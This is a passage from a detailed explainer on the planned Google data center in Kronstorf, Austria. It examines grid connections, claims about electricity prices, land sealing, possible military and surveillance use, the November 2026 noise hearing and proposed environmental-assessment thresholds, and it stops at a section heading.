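APG told Kotrba that it had capacity ready for the first phase. The expansion would need a new 380-kilovolt line, which could start operating in 2032 at the earliest. Google would pay for all of it. The line could be short, since Ernsthofen, one of the country's largest substations, is just across the Enns.

Under this timetable, the new halls could be finished around 2029, three years before they can draw full power. The debate has mostly ignored that the site therefore cannot use the 4.38 terawatt-hours until the 2030s, however busy the computers are.

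It also qualifies the assurance by E-Control's Alfons Haber that Upper Austria had the grid connections for up to 500 megawatts. He may have meant the capacity of the nearby substations, in which case the line still has to be built. E-Control has no known estimate of how data centers affect Austrian electricity prices.

Google's payment for the line spares other customers the most obvious cost, but they may still bear others. A large consumer can overload lines further away. When that happens in Austria, APG pays power stations on either side of the bottleneck to change their output, and the cost is added to everyone's grid fees. Whether other customers end up paying more depends on how much Google pays in fees over the years and how much reinforcement the wider network needs because of the site.

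Other projects are competing for capacity on the same network. Steininger and Groll report connection requests of up to 30,000 megawatts, about three times Austria's peak demand, from data centers, battery storage, hydrogen plants and new wind and solar parks. Norbert Haslauer, who heads Netz Oberösterreich, put the requests from data centers alone at about 6,000 megawatts, while the industry association had spoken of 500.

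APG's head, Gerhard Christiner, said the existing grid could not handle 30,000 megawatts even if developers built only some of the projects, and that his company would have to change its expansion plans. He also ruled out building an extra 380-kilovolt line wherever an operator wanted a data center.

Many of these requests will never lead to a data center. Stefan Wala of the bank Kommunalkredit said that many prospective operators have a plot of land near a grid connection but no properly defined business plan. Until these operators drop out, they may still delay others, because Austria has barely settled how to ration grid access. Prchal (2026), in *Wie Rechenzentren unsere Stromversorgung ans Limit bringen*, warned of bottlenecks and power cuts unless the country greatly expands its grids and renewable energy. Kronstorf alone is unlikely to cause either, because APG can refuse or delay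 a connection it cannot supply, as the 2032 date shows.

### The American evidence on prices

In a statement on the Attac Österreich website, the activists list rising electricity prices among the harms they say are already visible in many places. Eisler said there were reports from the United States of prices tripling or even quadrupling around data centers, and that the same would happen in Austria if people did nothing.

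He named no source, but his numbers resemble those in a Bloomberg analysis from autumn 2025, which compared electricity prices at tens of thousands of American locations with prices five years earlier. Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) reports that costs had risen by as much as 267 per cent in some areas close to data centers. A 267 per cent rise brings a price to 3.67 times its old level, so "tripled or even quadrupled" is a fair rounding.

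Eisler was wrong to apply this to consumers. Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring* shows that the analysis measured wholesale prices, and the highest increase found was 267 per cent. Two household bills in the same coverage rose painfully, but by far less than a tripling: one by 80 per cent in three years, and the other by over 25 per cent in a single jump.

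Bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices because they also cover the grid and other costs. If a household pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, of which 3 cents are the wholesale price, a 267 per cent rise in the wholesale price brings the total to 23 cents, an increase of 53 per cent. The wholesale increase is also large partly because it is measured from 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and prices were unusually low.

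The average US residential electricity price rose 6.5 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, from 16.41 to 17.47 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Axios' *Electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). In Maine, which has very few data centers, it rose 36.3 per cent.

Maine is not an isolated case. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill* compared states and found no clear relationship between a state's data center capacity and the change in its residential electricity prices. Other causes, such as replacing old equipment, also push bills up. The comparison could still miss an effect, because many American electricity markets cover several states, and a data center in one can raise prices in a neighboring state.

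Research that looks more closely at demand gives a mixed answer. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by an American energy consultancy, reports three findings:

- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that large price increases did not generally go together with growing demand. The exception was the area of PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from the East Coast to Chicago.
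- A working paper from Georgia Tech examined a subset of American counties after their first data center arrived. It found a small average increase in retail prices, though E3 warns that this may not apply to today's much larger clusters.
- E3's own analysis of PJM's capacity auctions found that growing demand, mainly from data centers, contributed to the price jump between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 delivery years.

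Capacity auctions pay power stations to be available when demand is high. The PJM price rose roughly ninefold between those two auctions, and customers in the region pay for the increase through their bills. This is the best American evidence for the activists' concern, because it shows how data centers can make electricity more expensive even for people who live far from them.

It does not carry over directly to Kronstorf, since Austria has no capacity market of this kind. Wholesale prices in large parts of the United States also vary between grid points, so they can rise sharply around a single cluster. Austria has one wholesale price for the whole country, so any increase caused by Google would be spread over all Austrian buyers and be correspondingly smaller in Kronstorf.

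Eisler also said that data center companies formed cartels with energy companies and passed the costs on to local consumers. He offered no evidence of a cartel, which is an illegal agreement, usually between competitors, to fix prices or divide up a market. His description is closer to a dispute among American regulators and consumer groups over whether special contracts for data centers make other customers pay part of the grid costs.

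The activists are therefore right that large data centers can raise prices, and the risk grows if Austria connects many of them faster than it builds power stations and lines. The evidence does not support a tripling of household prices around Kronstorf.

### Google's promises on energy and heat

Google wants to run the Kronstorf site on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030, Vindobona reports. This goal is stricter than buying enough green electricity to match a year's consumption, because Google couldn't use surplus solar power from July to offset fossil power used on a windless night in January.

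According to Kotrba, data center operators usually buy power through long-term contracts with several suppliers, which can be anywhere in Europe. When wind and sun fall short, some of the electricity comes from other sources, including plants that burn fuel, and operators may buy carbon certificates to balance their carbon accounts. Google has not published supply contracts that would show how it will get cleaner power for Kronstorf. The target date also falls at least two years before the expansion can get its full grid connection.

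Schamschula also objects that, whatever certificates the operator buys, the site takes power from the grid that other plants, possibly fossil ones, must replace at peak times. This is true if Google buys electricity from existing hydropower stations, because their previous customers then need another supplier, but much less so if it pays for new wind farms and storage that nobody would otherwise have built.

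The solar panels on the roofs will supply almost none of the site's electricity. The permitted 1 megawatt would generate about 1 gigawatt-hour a year in Austria. At full load, the first phase would use that much in under seven hours.

Google's offer of free waste heat could matter more. The offer is open to "eligible partners", according to w.media's *Google to build data center in Kronstorf, Austria* (2026), but someone still has to build the pipes and find customers for the heat.

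At full load, the first phase would give off far more heat than Kronstorf could use. If each of the municipality's roughly 1,500 households needed 15,000 kilowatt-hours a year for heating, together they would use less than 2 per cent of it. All the district heating networks in Upper Austria delivered about 3.1 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to Dell's figures. The first phase could theoretically supply over 40 per cent of that, but much of its heat would come in summer, and the larger towns are kilometres away.

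BIRK has called for a legal duty to use waste heat, but Schamschula points out that Upper Austria's energy efficiency act already imposes one on data centers with an energy input above 1 megawatt. The act follows an EU directive that exempts operators who can show that using the heat is technically or economically unfeasible. Google's offer is therefore partly a response to a legal requirement, and the company could cite the lack of a customer to seek an exemption.

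### What "50 hectares" means

At the permit hearing in November 2026, the company broke down the land for all stages, as News.at reports:

| Use | Hectares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer halls and offices | 8.2 | 17% |
| Cooling towers, generators and other technical plant | 3.0 | 6% |
| Roads and paths | 10.8 | 22% |
| Unsealed land | 27.2 | 55% |
| Total | 49.2 | 100% |

Fifty hectares is thus roughly the size of the property. Buildings, technical plant and roads would cover 22 hectares, with roads and paths taking up more room than the halls and offices. The claim that Google will concrete over 50 hectares puts the sealed area at more than twice its planned size.

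The larger number is still the right one for the loss of farmland. The 27 unsealed hectares can absorb rain and support plants, but they lie inside the data center's grounds, and farmers will no longer work them as ordinary fields. Google and its critics can each cite a correct figure because they are measuring different things.

Stopping construction would preserve the remaining open soil, but the site is zoned for business, so another company could build there unless the zoning changed.

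The first phase accounts for nearly 14 hectares of the sealing, which leaves about 8 for the expansion if both figures count the same surfaces. Stopping only the two new halls would therefore prevent a little over a third of the planned sealing.

The site is small compared with the amount of land Austria develops each year. In the early 2020s, the country was turning roughly 11 to 12 hectares of open land a day, or more than 4,000 hectares a year, into building land, roads and other developed areas. The Google property equals just over four days of that development, or about 1.2 per cent of a year's total. Under the federal target of 2.5 hectares a day, it would use up twenty days' allowance, or over 5 per cent of the yearly total. These shares are approximate because estimates vary with the method of counting.

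Still, 49 hectares is a lot of land for a single company in a municipality as small as Kronstorf. Generating the electricity could require much more land elsewhere. A hectare of ground-mounted solar panels in Austria produces about 1 gigawatt-hour a year, so generating 4.38 terawatt-hours that way would take around 4,400 hectares, about 90 times the area of the site. Wind turbines would occupy far less ground, and panels on existing roofs would need no new land.

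## Testing the claim about military and surveillance AI

In their statement on the website of Attac Österreich, the activists said that the Kronstorf site would mostly train and run AI, which would help improve mass surveillance and develop autonomous weapons. They pointed to Google's contracts with the Pentagon, which they said were worth billions, and to its work for the Israeli government under Project Nimbus.

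Google does work for both governments, and the activists have good reasons to worry about how those governments use its AI. But no public document connects the building in Kronstorf to that work.

### What Google says the site is for

In its April announcement, Google said the site would support AI and its own services, such as Search and Maps. Its regional head, Christine Antlanger-Winter, said the investment would give businesses, public institutions and people throughout Austria better access to Google's technology. This suggests Google also wants to serve outside customers from the site, but she did not name any.

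No known public document names a customer or states how much of the capacity will go to AI. The activists' "mostly" is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one for the expansion, because the planned power per square metre suits AI chips. But power density does not show whether the chips will train models or answer requests, or for whom.

Google plans to open the first phase in 2027, so all its military work to date has run elsewhere.

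### Google's contracts with the Pentagon

| Date | Agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Up to $9 billion for all four companies |
| July 2025 | Prototypes of military AI tools | Up to $200 million |
| September 2025 | Army cloud order under JWCC | $46.8 million |
| April 2026 | Use of Google's AI for classified work | Not public |
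| 2026 | Navy cloud order under JWCC | Not public |

JWCC is a framework contract through which the US armed forces order cloud services. It covers unclassified, secret and top secret work (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). The $9 billion is a ceiling, and the four companies compete for orders.

By 2025 the Pentagon had ordered 2.7 billion dollars' worth of services from the four companies, about half of them for unclassified work, according to MeriTalk (2025). HigherGov's commercial database entry *HC105023D0002* put the potential value of all Google's orders at 84 million dollars in December 2025, or about 3 per cent of the total. More than half of that came from the Army order, which is listed in SAM Daily's award notice *JWCC Google Cloud Platform IL 2-6 ECMA* (2025).

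Another database, Federal Compass' *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC)*, shows only 8.8 million dollars for Google. It lists the Army order at 3.7 million, so it probably counts just the money already committed to each order.

The AI contract of July 2025 also has a ceiling far above its initial value. Google announced it as a $200 million contract (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*), but HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* lists an initial value of just under $2 million.

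The 200 million and the 84 million add up to at most 284 million dollars for Google. "Contracts worth billions" is therefore correct only for the ceiling that Google shares with three competitors. The true total may be higher, because the value of the classified agreement is unknown and, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*, the Navy placed a new order with each of the four companies in 2026.

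The activists have stronger evidence for their claim about what the contracts are for. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Google and three other AI companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included "warfighting" and military intelligence. The Pentagon hoped to refine the companies' models for areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Google did not comment on the papers.

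The US military also uses Google's AI for everyday work. Its internal AI portal, GenAI.mil, started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had 1.5 million daily users six months later, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). The competing models ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal on 31 August 2026, the day after the roof protest, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

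### Google's rules on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

In February 2025 Google dropped both promises. Its new principles commit it to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but do not rule out particular uses. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together, including on national security.

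The classified agreement followed in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google confirmed it had amended its Pentagon contract. On 1 May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named Google among eight companies whose AI the military would use on classified networks. (President Trump has renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

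The contract itself is not public. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post gives the wording reported by the technology news site The Information, which Reuters could not verify:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The two sides agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
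- Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). If the rest of the wording is accurate, the safeguards are weak. "Domestic" surveillance means surveillance inside the United States, so the clause would not protect people in Austria or Gaza. The contract would also allow autonomous weapons with human oversight, and Google could not block a lawful use it disliked.

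Google told the Washington Examiner that it supported government agencies in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and the defence of critical infrastructure. It said that providing access to its commercial models under standard industry terms was a responsible approach. It also said it remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

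Many employees did not find this reassuring. More than 600 had asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, arguing that Google otherwise could not know about harmful uses or stop them. In October, two researchers left the company's AI laboratory over its military work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### Project Nimbus

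Google and Amazon signed the Nimbus contract with the Israeli government in 2021. It is worth 1.2 billion dollars and covers cloud computing and AI, but its details have remained secret, according to IsraelValley's *« Project Nimbus ». Google et Amazon ont signé un contrat* (2026). The split of the money between the two companies is not publicly known.

Google has long said that Nimbus is for civilian ministries, such as finance, health and education, which use its ordinary commercial cloud under its terms of service. It says the work is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

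Press reports have cast doubt on this. In April 2024, Time reported that Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud. In October 2025, the Guardian reported that the contract barred Google and Amazon from cutting off the government, even if it broke their terms of service. Training materials that became public in 2022 showed that Google offered Israeli users tools for detecting faces and tracking objects in video. The activists' claim that Nimbus includes surveillance and tracking technology therefore has some basis, though the availability of these tools does not prove how the army used them.

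The clearest recent evidence of surveillance in a commercial cloud concerns Amazon. Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) reports, citing documents obtained by the Guardian, that the Israeli army moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition. This shows what an army can do with rented computing power, but it would be wrong to attribute the project to Google.

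Nimbus is also weak evidence about Kronstorf, because the contract required the companies to set up cloud sites inside Israel and keep the government's data there. Google opened its Israeli cloud region in 2022.

### How Google spreads its work across sites

According to a submission in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, evidently from Google, the company has seven data centers in Europe and 13 cloud regions. A cloud region is a location customers can choose for their data and programs, and it can also use rented buildings. Google announced plans for a region in Austria in 2022, but its April announcement does not specify whether Kronstorf will be part of it.

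Google decides where its own services run. Its software sends a search request to a nearby site with free capacity and switches to another if that site fails. Google can also copy a trained AI model to any site that handles requests.

Kronstorf could therefore serve military purposes in two quite different ways.

An army could store data or run programs there, though the Pentagon is unlikely to. Its standard contract clause, *Cloud computing services*, requires providers to keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas unless the data is on the Pentagon's own premises. The matching procurement rule, *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, lets officials authorise exceptions. Kelly's announcement of the AI contract also refers only to Google's infrastructure in the contiguous United States. For the most sensitive data, it mentions "air-gapped"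 systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Other armed forces have their own rules, so these restrictions do not exclude every military customer.

Google could also train a general model in Kronstorf and let an army use a copy elsewhere. This is more plausible, because Google says it gives the Pentagon access to its commercial models. If it trained a future version of Gemini partly in Kronstorf, the site would contribute to the Pentagon's AI without holding any military data. But so would every other site used in the training, and the model would also serve schools, companies and ordinary users.

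Public information can therefore neither show nor rule out military use of Kronstorf. Thomas Fink claimed at the July rally that military and surveillance work would take up a considerable part of the additional computing power. That claim goes further than the evidence.

### What disclosure could show

If operators disclosed the planned use of data centers, as the activists demand, that would help with some of these questions. Google could publish how much of the site's capacity consists of AI chips, whether it will train models there and whether it will sell computing power to outside customers. That would test the claim that the site is mostly for AI. Google can reassign machines quickly, so a yearly report would be more useful than a single statement before the opening.

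Google would probably refuse to publish a full customer list, citing trade secrets. A narrower request, for the work locations approved under its Pentagon cloud contract, could work better. The published version of the Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023) leaves the space for these locations blank. If the Pentagon released Google's list and any permissions to store data abroad, people in Austria could see whether Kronstorf was among the locations.

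Neither step would reveal what happens to a model after Google copies it to a military network. To learn that, the public would need the contract terms and some account of how the military uses the model. Even a US senator, who has much more leverage over the Pentagon than Upper Austria's state government, had trouble getting these. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defence secretary that his department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details, and asked for the full terms of all eight agreements.

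Proposals for more data center transparency in Europe tend to focus on resources. *Nachhaltige europäische Rechenzentren* (2026), a paper by the Greens in the German Bundestag, calls for a public register of data centers' consumption data. Residents could use such a register to check claims about electricity and water, but not to find out whom the computers serve.

### War and surveillance as drivers of the boom

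Eisler made a much broader claim, that war and surveillance are the main cause of the worldwide data center boom.

Google's known military income is far too small to support this claim. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about 43 billion dollars in revenue for its cloud division in 2024. Even if the Pentagon paid the known maximum of 284 million dollars in a single year, that would be less than 1 per cent of the division's revenue.

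Google also spends far more on computing than its known Pentagon contracts are worth. It agreed to pay SpaceX about 920 million dollars a month for AI computing capacity, according to *920 מיליון דולר בחודש* (הרשלג, 2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes. One monthly payment is more than three times the known maximum value of Google's Pentagon contracts. Alphabet invested more than 50 billion dollars in 2024, mostly in servers and data centers, while the Pentagon's JWCC orders from all four companies came to 2.7 billion dollars over almost three years.

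These figures leave out secret contracts and spending by most other governments, so military demand is certainly larger than the published sums. It is also growing quickly, with GenAI.mil rising from 80,000 to 1.5 million users. But hidden military spending would have to exceed all commercial demand to be the main cause of the boom, and Eisler offered no evidence that it does.

His claim is stronger if "surveillance" includes companies tracking people to show them advertisements. Advertising brought in about three quarters of Alphabet's revenue in 2024, and much of it depends on user data. But Eisler mentioned surveillance alongside war, and advertising was Google's main business long before the AI boom.

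The published figures suggest a different connection between the boom and the military. Commercial customers and advertisers pay for most of the data centers and models, and the Pentagon then buys access for a small fraction of what they cost to build.

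## Demonstrations, the permit hearing and a draft law, September to December 2026

In the months after the roof protest, public debate focused mainly on jobs, noise and environmental law, much less on military AI. The federal government also proposed Austria's first environmental assessment rule written for data centers.

### Support from business and labour

On 14 September, the state's Economic Chamber, Chamber of Labour and Federation of Industries joined Markus Achleitner in backing the project. They expected it to help regional companies, innovation, digitalisation and Upper Austria's international competitiveness, according to MeinBezirk.at's *Google-Rechenzentrum in Kronstorf* (2026).

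The Chamber of Labour's support is the most notable of the three. Austrian law requires nearly all employees to belong to it and nearly all businesses to belong to the Economic Chamber, and the two chambers often disagree. Their agreement matters politically, but it is weak evidence of what individual workers or business owners think because membership is compulsory.

Achleitner argued that an investment of billions was especially valuable while the economy was weak, because it would bring local companies new business. He also wanted to combine AI with the experience of the state's manufacturers. He named four uses that need a lot of computing power: simulations, intelligent robots, AI-based production and digital twins, which are computer models of real machines or factories. Doris Hummer, the president of the Economic Chamber, saw opportunities above all for the regional economy.

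The evidence for new business is good, since more than 80 Upper Austrian companies had been involved in the construction by October. The argument about computing power is weaker. A factory in Linz can already rent computers from Google or its competitors over the internet, and for a simulation that runs for hours, it hardly matters whether they are 20 or 500 kilometres away. Robots that need an answer within milliseconds usually have their computer in the factory. A local site would mainly help companies that must keep their data in Austria, and only if Google rents out computing power from Kronstorf.

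### The demonstration in Linz

About 400 people marched through central Linz in September, demanding "strict ecological and democratic rules" for building data centers. WOZ describes a mixed crowd that included Fridays for Future, Omas gegen Rechts ("Grannies against the Right"), environmental activists and communists. The march was probably the one that BIRK, the residents' initiative, had called for 11 September. Euronews' *Hundreds protest Google data centre planned for small Austrian town* (2026) also puts the turnout at 400 and lists the residents' concerns as a lack of transparency and open questions about cooling, water use and the river Enns.

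The turnout was at least twice that of the July rally in Kronstorf. WOZ reports that the march was still small for a city of more than 200,000 people, but that participants could hardly believe how many had come. Austria already had more than fifty data centers, and almost nobody had paid attention to them until a few months earlier.

The activists on the roof wanted construction to stop, whereas the marchers demanded strict rules, which would still allow a data center that complied with them. Parliament could deliver such rules because the environment ministry was already preparing to amend the EIA Act. However, the slogan left open how large a data center had to be for the rules to apply, and this became the main point of dispute once the ministry published its draft.

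### The comparison with Zwentendorf

Opponents of the data center often recall the nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube north-west of Vienna. Construction of the plant, designed for about 700 megawatts, began in 1972 and was finished by 1978. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, called a referendum that he expected to win. On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent voted against starting it up, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of more than three million. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the following month.

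The memory is also local. Utilities planned a second nuclear power station at St. Pantaleon, about ten kilometres from Kronstorf, but never built it.

At Zwentendorf, too, opponents faced an expensive project at a late stage, and the government, industry and organised labour supported it. The opposition movement also brought together people who agreed on little else.

But the opponents of Zwentendorf won through a referendum, which the opponents in Kronstorf cannot force. Austria holds binding national referendums only on laws that parliament has already passed, and for an ordinary law parliament decides whether to hold one. Citizens can start a formal popular initiative, but even 100,000 signatures only oblige parliament to debate it. BIRK's petition was not such an initiative.

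A compromise is also easier to imagine in Kronstorf than it was in Zwentendorf, because the dangers are different. Many opponents of nuclear power believed that no rule could make the risk of a serious accident acceptable. The effects of a data center depend much more on its size, cooling and source of electricity, so rules can reduce them.

In 1978, supporters of the Zwentendorf power station could ask its opponents where the country would get its electricity without it. In Kronstorf, opponents can ask supporters where the site's electricity will come from, because the enlarged site could draw up to 500 megawatts, more than 70 per cent of what Zwentendorf would have supplied.

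### The hearing of 16 November

The hearing on the building and trade permits for the expansion took place in a public hall in Kronstorf on a Monday. Google's company Volo zwei wants to add two 12-metre-high computer halls with their own emergency generators and a substation. News.at reports that the hearing dealt mainly with residents' worries about noise.

The company presented calculated noise levels of 28 to 36 decibels during the day and 27 to 35 at night, with the plant running around the clock. It described the maximum as "between whispering and a refrigerator". The comparison fairly describes the loudness but leaves out that the cooling towers would run all night.

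The figures from the trade permit for the first phase help to put these levels in context:

| Noise at night | Decibels |
|---|---|
| Quietest hour measured before construction | 20 |
| First phase, hot weather, worst-affected house | 33 |
| Expansion, calculated range | 27 to 35 |
| Existing night-time average | at least 36 |
| Level up to which housing counts as undisturbed | 45 |

News.at does not specify whether the new range covers all three halls or only the two new ones. If it covers all three, its highest value is only 2 decibels above the first phase's. If it covers only the new halls, the first hall's noise has to be added. Two equally loud sources together are only 3 decibels louder than one, so a house that received 33 decibels from the first hall and 35 from the new ones would get about 37 in total. Adding the existing night-time average brings the total to about 40 decibels,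 still below 45.

If the authority uses the same standard as for the first phase, it is unlikely to refuse the expansion because of noise. Residents could still hear the plant clearly. In the quietest hour, 35 to 37 decibels would sound about three times as loud as the 20 decibels measured there before.

The calculation for round-the-clock operation probably leaves out the test runs of the diesel generators. The first phase alone has 36 generators, each tested for 18.5 hours a year, which adds up to 666 hours if the company runs them one at a time. The new halls would add more, so the time of day when the company may run the tests could matter to neighbours as much as the average noise.

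BIRK said the next permit was being "whipped through" before the pumping tests on the wells were complete, which raised "big questions". But the agenda did not include groundwater, electricity use, the loss of farmland or the purpose of the computers.

The hearing was still important for neighbours who might want to appeal, because it was their last chance to object. Anyone who did not object on 16 November normally cannot challenge the trade permit later, even if the noise turns out to be louder than calculated.

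The authorities did not decide that day. News.at expected the decision to take some time and to come in writing. For the first phase, the district authority had issued the trade permit just 33 days after the hearing, but in July Stadler had reported that the decision on the full build-out would come in the first half of 2027.

### The missing entry in European and Austrian law

The November hearing was narrow because Upper Austria's state government had ruled in 2020 that the site needed no EIA. MeinBezirk reports that the government had its lawyers review the question in September 2026, after neighbouring Lower Austria required an EIA for a data center in Leopoldsdorf because of its emergency diesel generators. The government kept to its earlier ruling.

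Schamschula's study, dated 15 July, is the most thorough analysis of the underlying gap. He wrote it for ÖKOBÜRO, an alliance of 21 environmental organisations that includes WWF and the study's publisher, GLOBAL 2000. He argues for stricter law, but his account of the existing rules is easy to check.

The gap comes from the European Union's EIA Directive, on which the Austrian Act is based. The directive has two lists. Projects on the first, such as refineries and large power stations, always need an EIA. For projects on the second, each country decides whether one is needed by setting thresholds or examining individual cases. Data centers are on neither list, and according to Schamschula no EU country had created its own EIA entry for them.

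Authorities have therefore used entries written for other kinds of projects. Ireland usually treats data centers as urban development, a category that includes shopping centres and car parks. Such a review focuses on matters like traffic, noise and sealed land, and electricity demand is not a standard part of it.

In Berlin, the generators of a planned data center led to a formal EIA. There are 40 engines and eight spares, each with a fuel heat capacity of 7.1 megawatts. The engines in Kronstorf are probably almost the same size, at an estimated 7.2 megawatts each. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the German EIA list explicitly includes combustion engines and the Austrian one does not.

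Schamschula does not want emergency generators to be the only test. An assessment based on them would focus on the noise and exhaust of machines that run for a few hours a year and give little attention to the electricity and water the data center uses every day. He also thinks the groundwater threshold of 10 million cubic metres a year is too high to be useful. According to the EIA database of the Environment Agency Austria, no project had ever reached it.

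The missing entry also affects who can take part. Schamschula writes that citizens' initiatives and recognised environmental organisations have full rights as parties only in an EIA procedure, where they can inspect all the documents and challenge the decision in court. He argues that the lack of such rights in the separate permit procedures breaches the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on public participation in environmental decisions. The treaty's compliance committee has repeatedly found fault with Austria.

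This puts BIRK at a practical disadvantage. In an EIA procedure, a citizens' initiative can take part as a group if it collects signatures from 200 voters in the affected and neighbouring municipalities, which BIRK could probably do. At the November hearing, its members could raise formal objections only as individual neighbours.

### The thresholds in the study

Schamschula proposes a new entry, 19a, based on a data center's electrical connection capacity. Every new data center of 50 megawatts or more would need a full EIA. One of 20 megawatts or more would also need a full EIA if it took cooling water from a river or the ground, or if others used less than half of its waste heat. A simplified procedure would apply from 10 megawatts, or from 5 megawatts in protected areas.

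Kronstorf takes its cooling water from wells, so the 20-megawatt threshold would apply there. The first phase alone is seven and a half times that size.

He links the threshold to water and heat to give companies a reason to save both. But he rejects fully exempting operators who sign a contract to supply waste heat. Such a contract can end after the authority has skipped the assessment, and a 200-megawatt air-cooled data center would not be assessed at all, despite its effects on the power grid.

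The study also proposes amending the directive to make an EIA compulsory throughout the EU for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The European Commission, by contrast, proposed in late 2025 to treat data centers as a strategic sector with faster permit procedures. Some intermediate steps would count as approved if an authority missed its deadline.

### Whether Austria can and should go further than the EU

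Austria can act without waiting for the EU because Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows member states to adopt stricter environmental protection than EU law requires. Schamschula also cites a December 2025 decision in which Austria's Administrative Court confirmed that countries may set stricter rules on which projects need an assessment.

He also suggests that Austria may be breaking EU law by exempting projects that use several terawatt-hours a year. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that countries may not set thresholds by size alone and ignore a project's location or its combined effects with other projects. This part of his argument is less convincing, because that case law concerns project types listed in the directive, and he notes that data centers are not among them. A court would first have to place them in a listed category, as the Irish authorities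 do.

The economic objection is that companies will build elsewhere if Austria tightens its rules alone. In June 2026, the German cabinet approved a bill to loosen energy efficiency rules for data centers, citing Germany's appeal as a location. Schamschula replies that an EIA is a procedure and does not prohibit anything. He adds that operators choose sites for their power, fibre-optic cables and cooling water, and that Ireland has the EU's highest density of data centers even though each one needs planning permission.

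His point about location fits Kronstorf well, because the site is next to a river and close to one of Austria's largest substations. But an EIA can add months or years to a project, and that delay may matter to a company with several suitable sites. Ireland has both a permit requirement and many data centers, but more companies might have built there without the requirement.

Other governments have gone beyond assessments. After the dispute over a Meta project in Zeewolde, the Netherlands stopped new hyperscale data centers in 2022 and then allowed them in only two municipalities. Its rules cover sites of at least 10 hectares and 70 megawatts, so they would apply to the first phase in Kronstorf.

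A case from Chile suggests what an assessment can change. In September 2024, an environmental court in Santiago partly overturned the permit for a Google data center in Cerrillos. It ordered the authorities to reassess the effect on groundwater, accounting for climate change and the country's long drought. The project switched from groundwater cooling to air cooling.

In Kronstorf, that outcome would please people who worry about their wells but alarm those who worry about noise. BIRK fears a switch to dry cooling because of the noise. An EIA would let one authority weigh water against noise in the same procedure, though it would not remove the conflict. The governor approved the wells more than ten months before the district authority ruled on the noise of the cooling towers that use the water.

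### The environment ministry's draft

The government was already planning to amend the EIA Act before the Kronstorf dispute grew. In slides from March 2026, the environment ministry, BMLUK, announced faster procedures and a single standard procedure to replace the existing two. It planned to leave the list of project types unchanged, so data centers would not have been added.

On 21 September, Environment Minister Norbert Totschnig of the ÖVP sent out a draft amendment to the EIA law for public consultation. Its general aims were still to speed up procedures, cut bureaucracy and make energy transition projects easier, according to APA-OTS's *Novelle des UVP-G*, but the ministry had changed its mind about data centers and now included them. MeinBezirk reports that new data centers would generally need an EIA from 100 megawatts of connected power, and that in certain protected areas the authority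 would examine each case from 50 megawatts.

GLOBAL 2000 (2026) welcomed the new entry but considered the threshold far too high. The Greens, who are in opposition at federal level, called the draft a gift to American technology billionaires in Die Grünen's *Zorba/Hammer zu UVP-Novelle* (2026). The proposals differ as follows:

| Proposal | EIA required from | Lower thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's draft | 100 MW | Case-by-case check from 50 MW in some protected areas |
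| The Greens | 50 MW | None proposed |
| GLOBAL 2000 | 50 MW | 20 MW if the site takes river water or groundwater, or if less than half its waste heat is used; 5 MW in protected areas |
| Schamschula | 50 MW | The same as GLOBAL 2000, plus a simplified procedure from 10 MW |

Süleyman Zorba, the Greens' spokesman on digital policy, said that a 99-megawatt data center could use more electricity than all the households in Graz and still avoid an EIA. This is true at full load, when the data center would use 0.87 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 0.56 for roughly 160,000 households using 3,500 kilowatt-hours each.

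His figure for water was less suitable. He told parliament that an Upper Austrian data center could discharge 5.8 million litres of warmed water a day into a river, as much as a city of 45,000 people uses. That figure covers only the water returned to the Enns. The larger amount that can evaporate matters more to the question of who gets water in a dry summer.

### Combined effects and the splitting of projects

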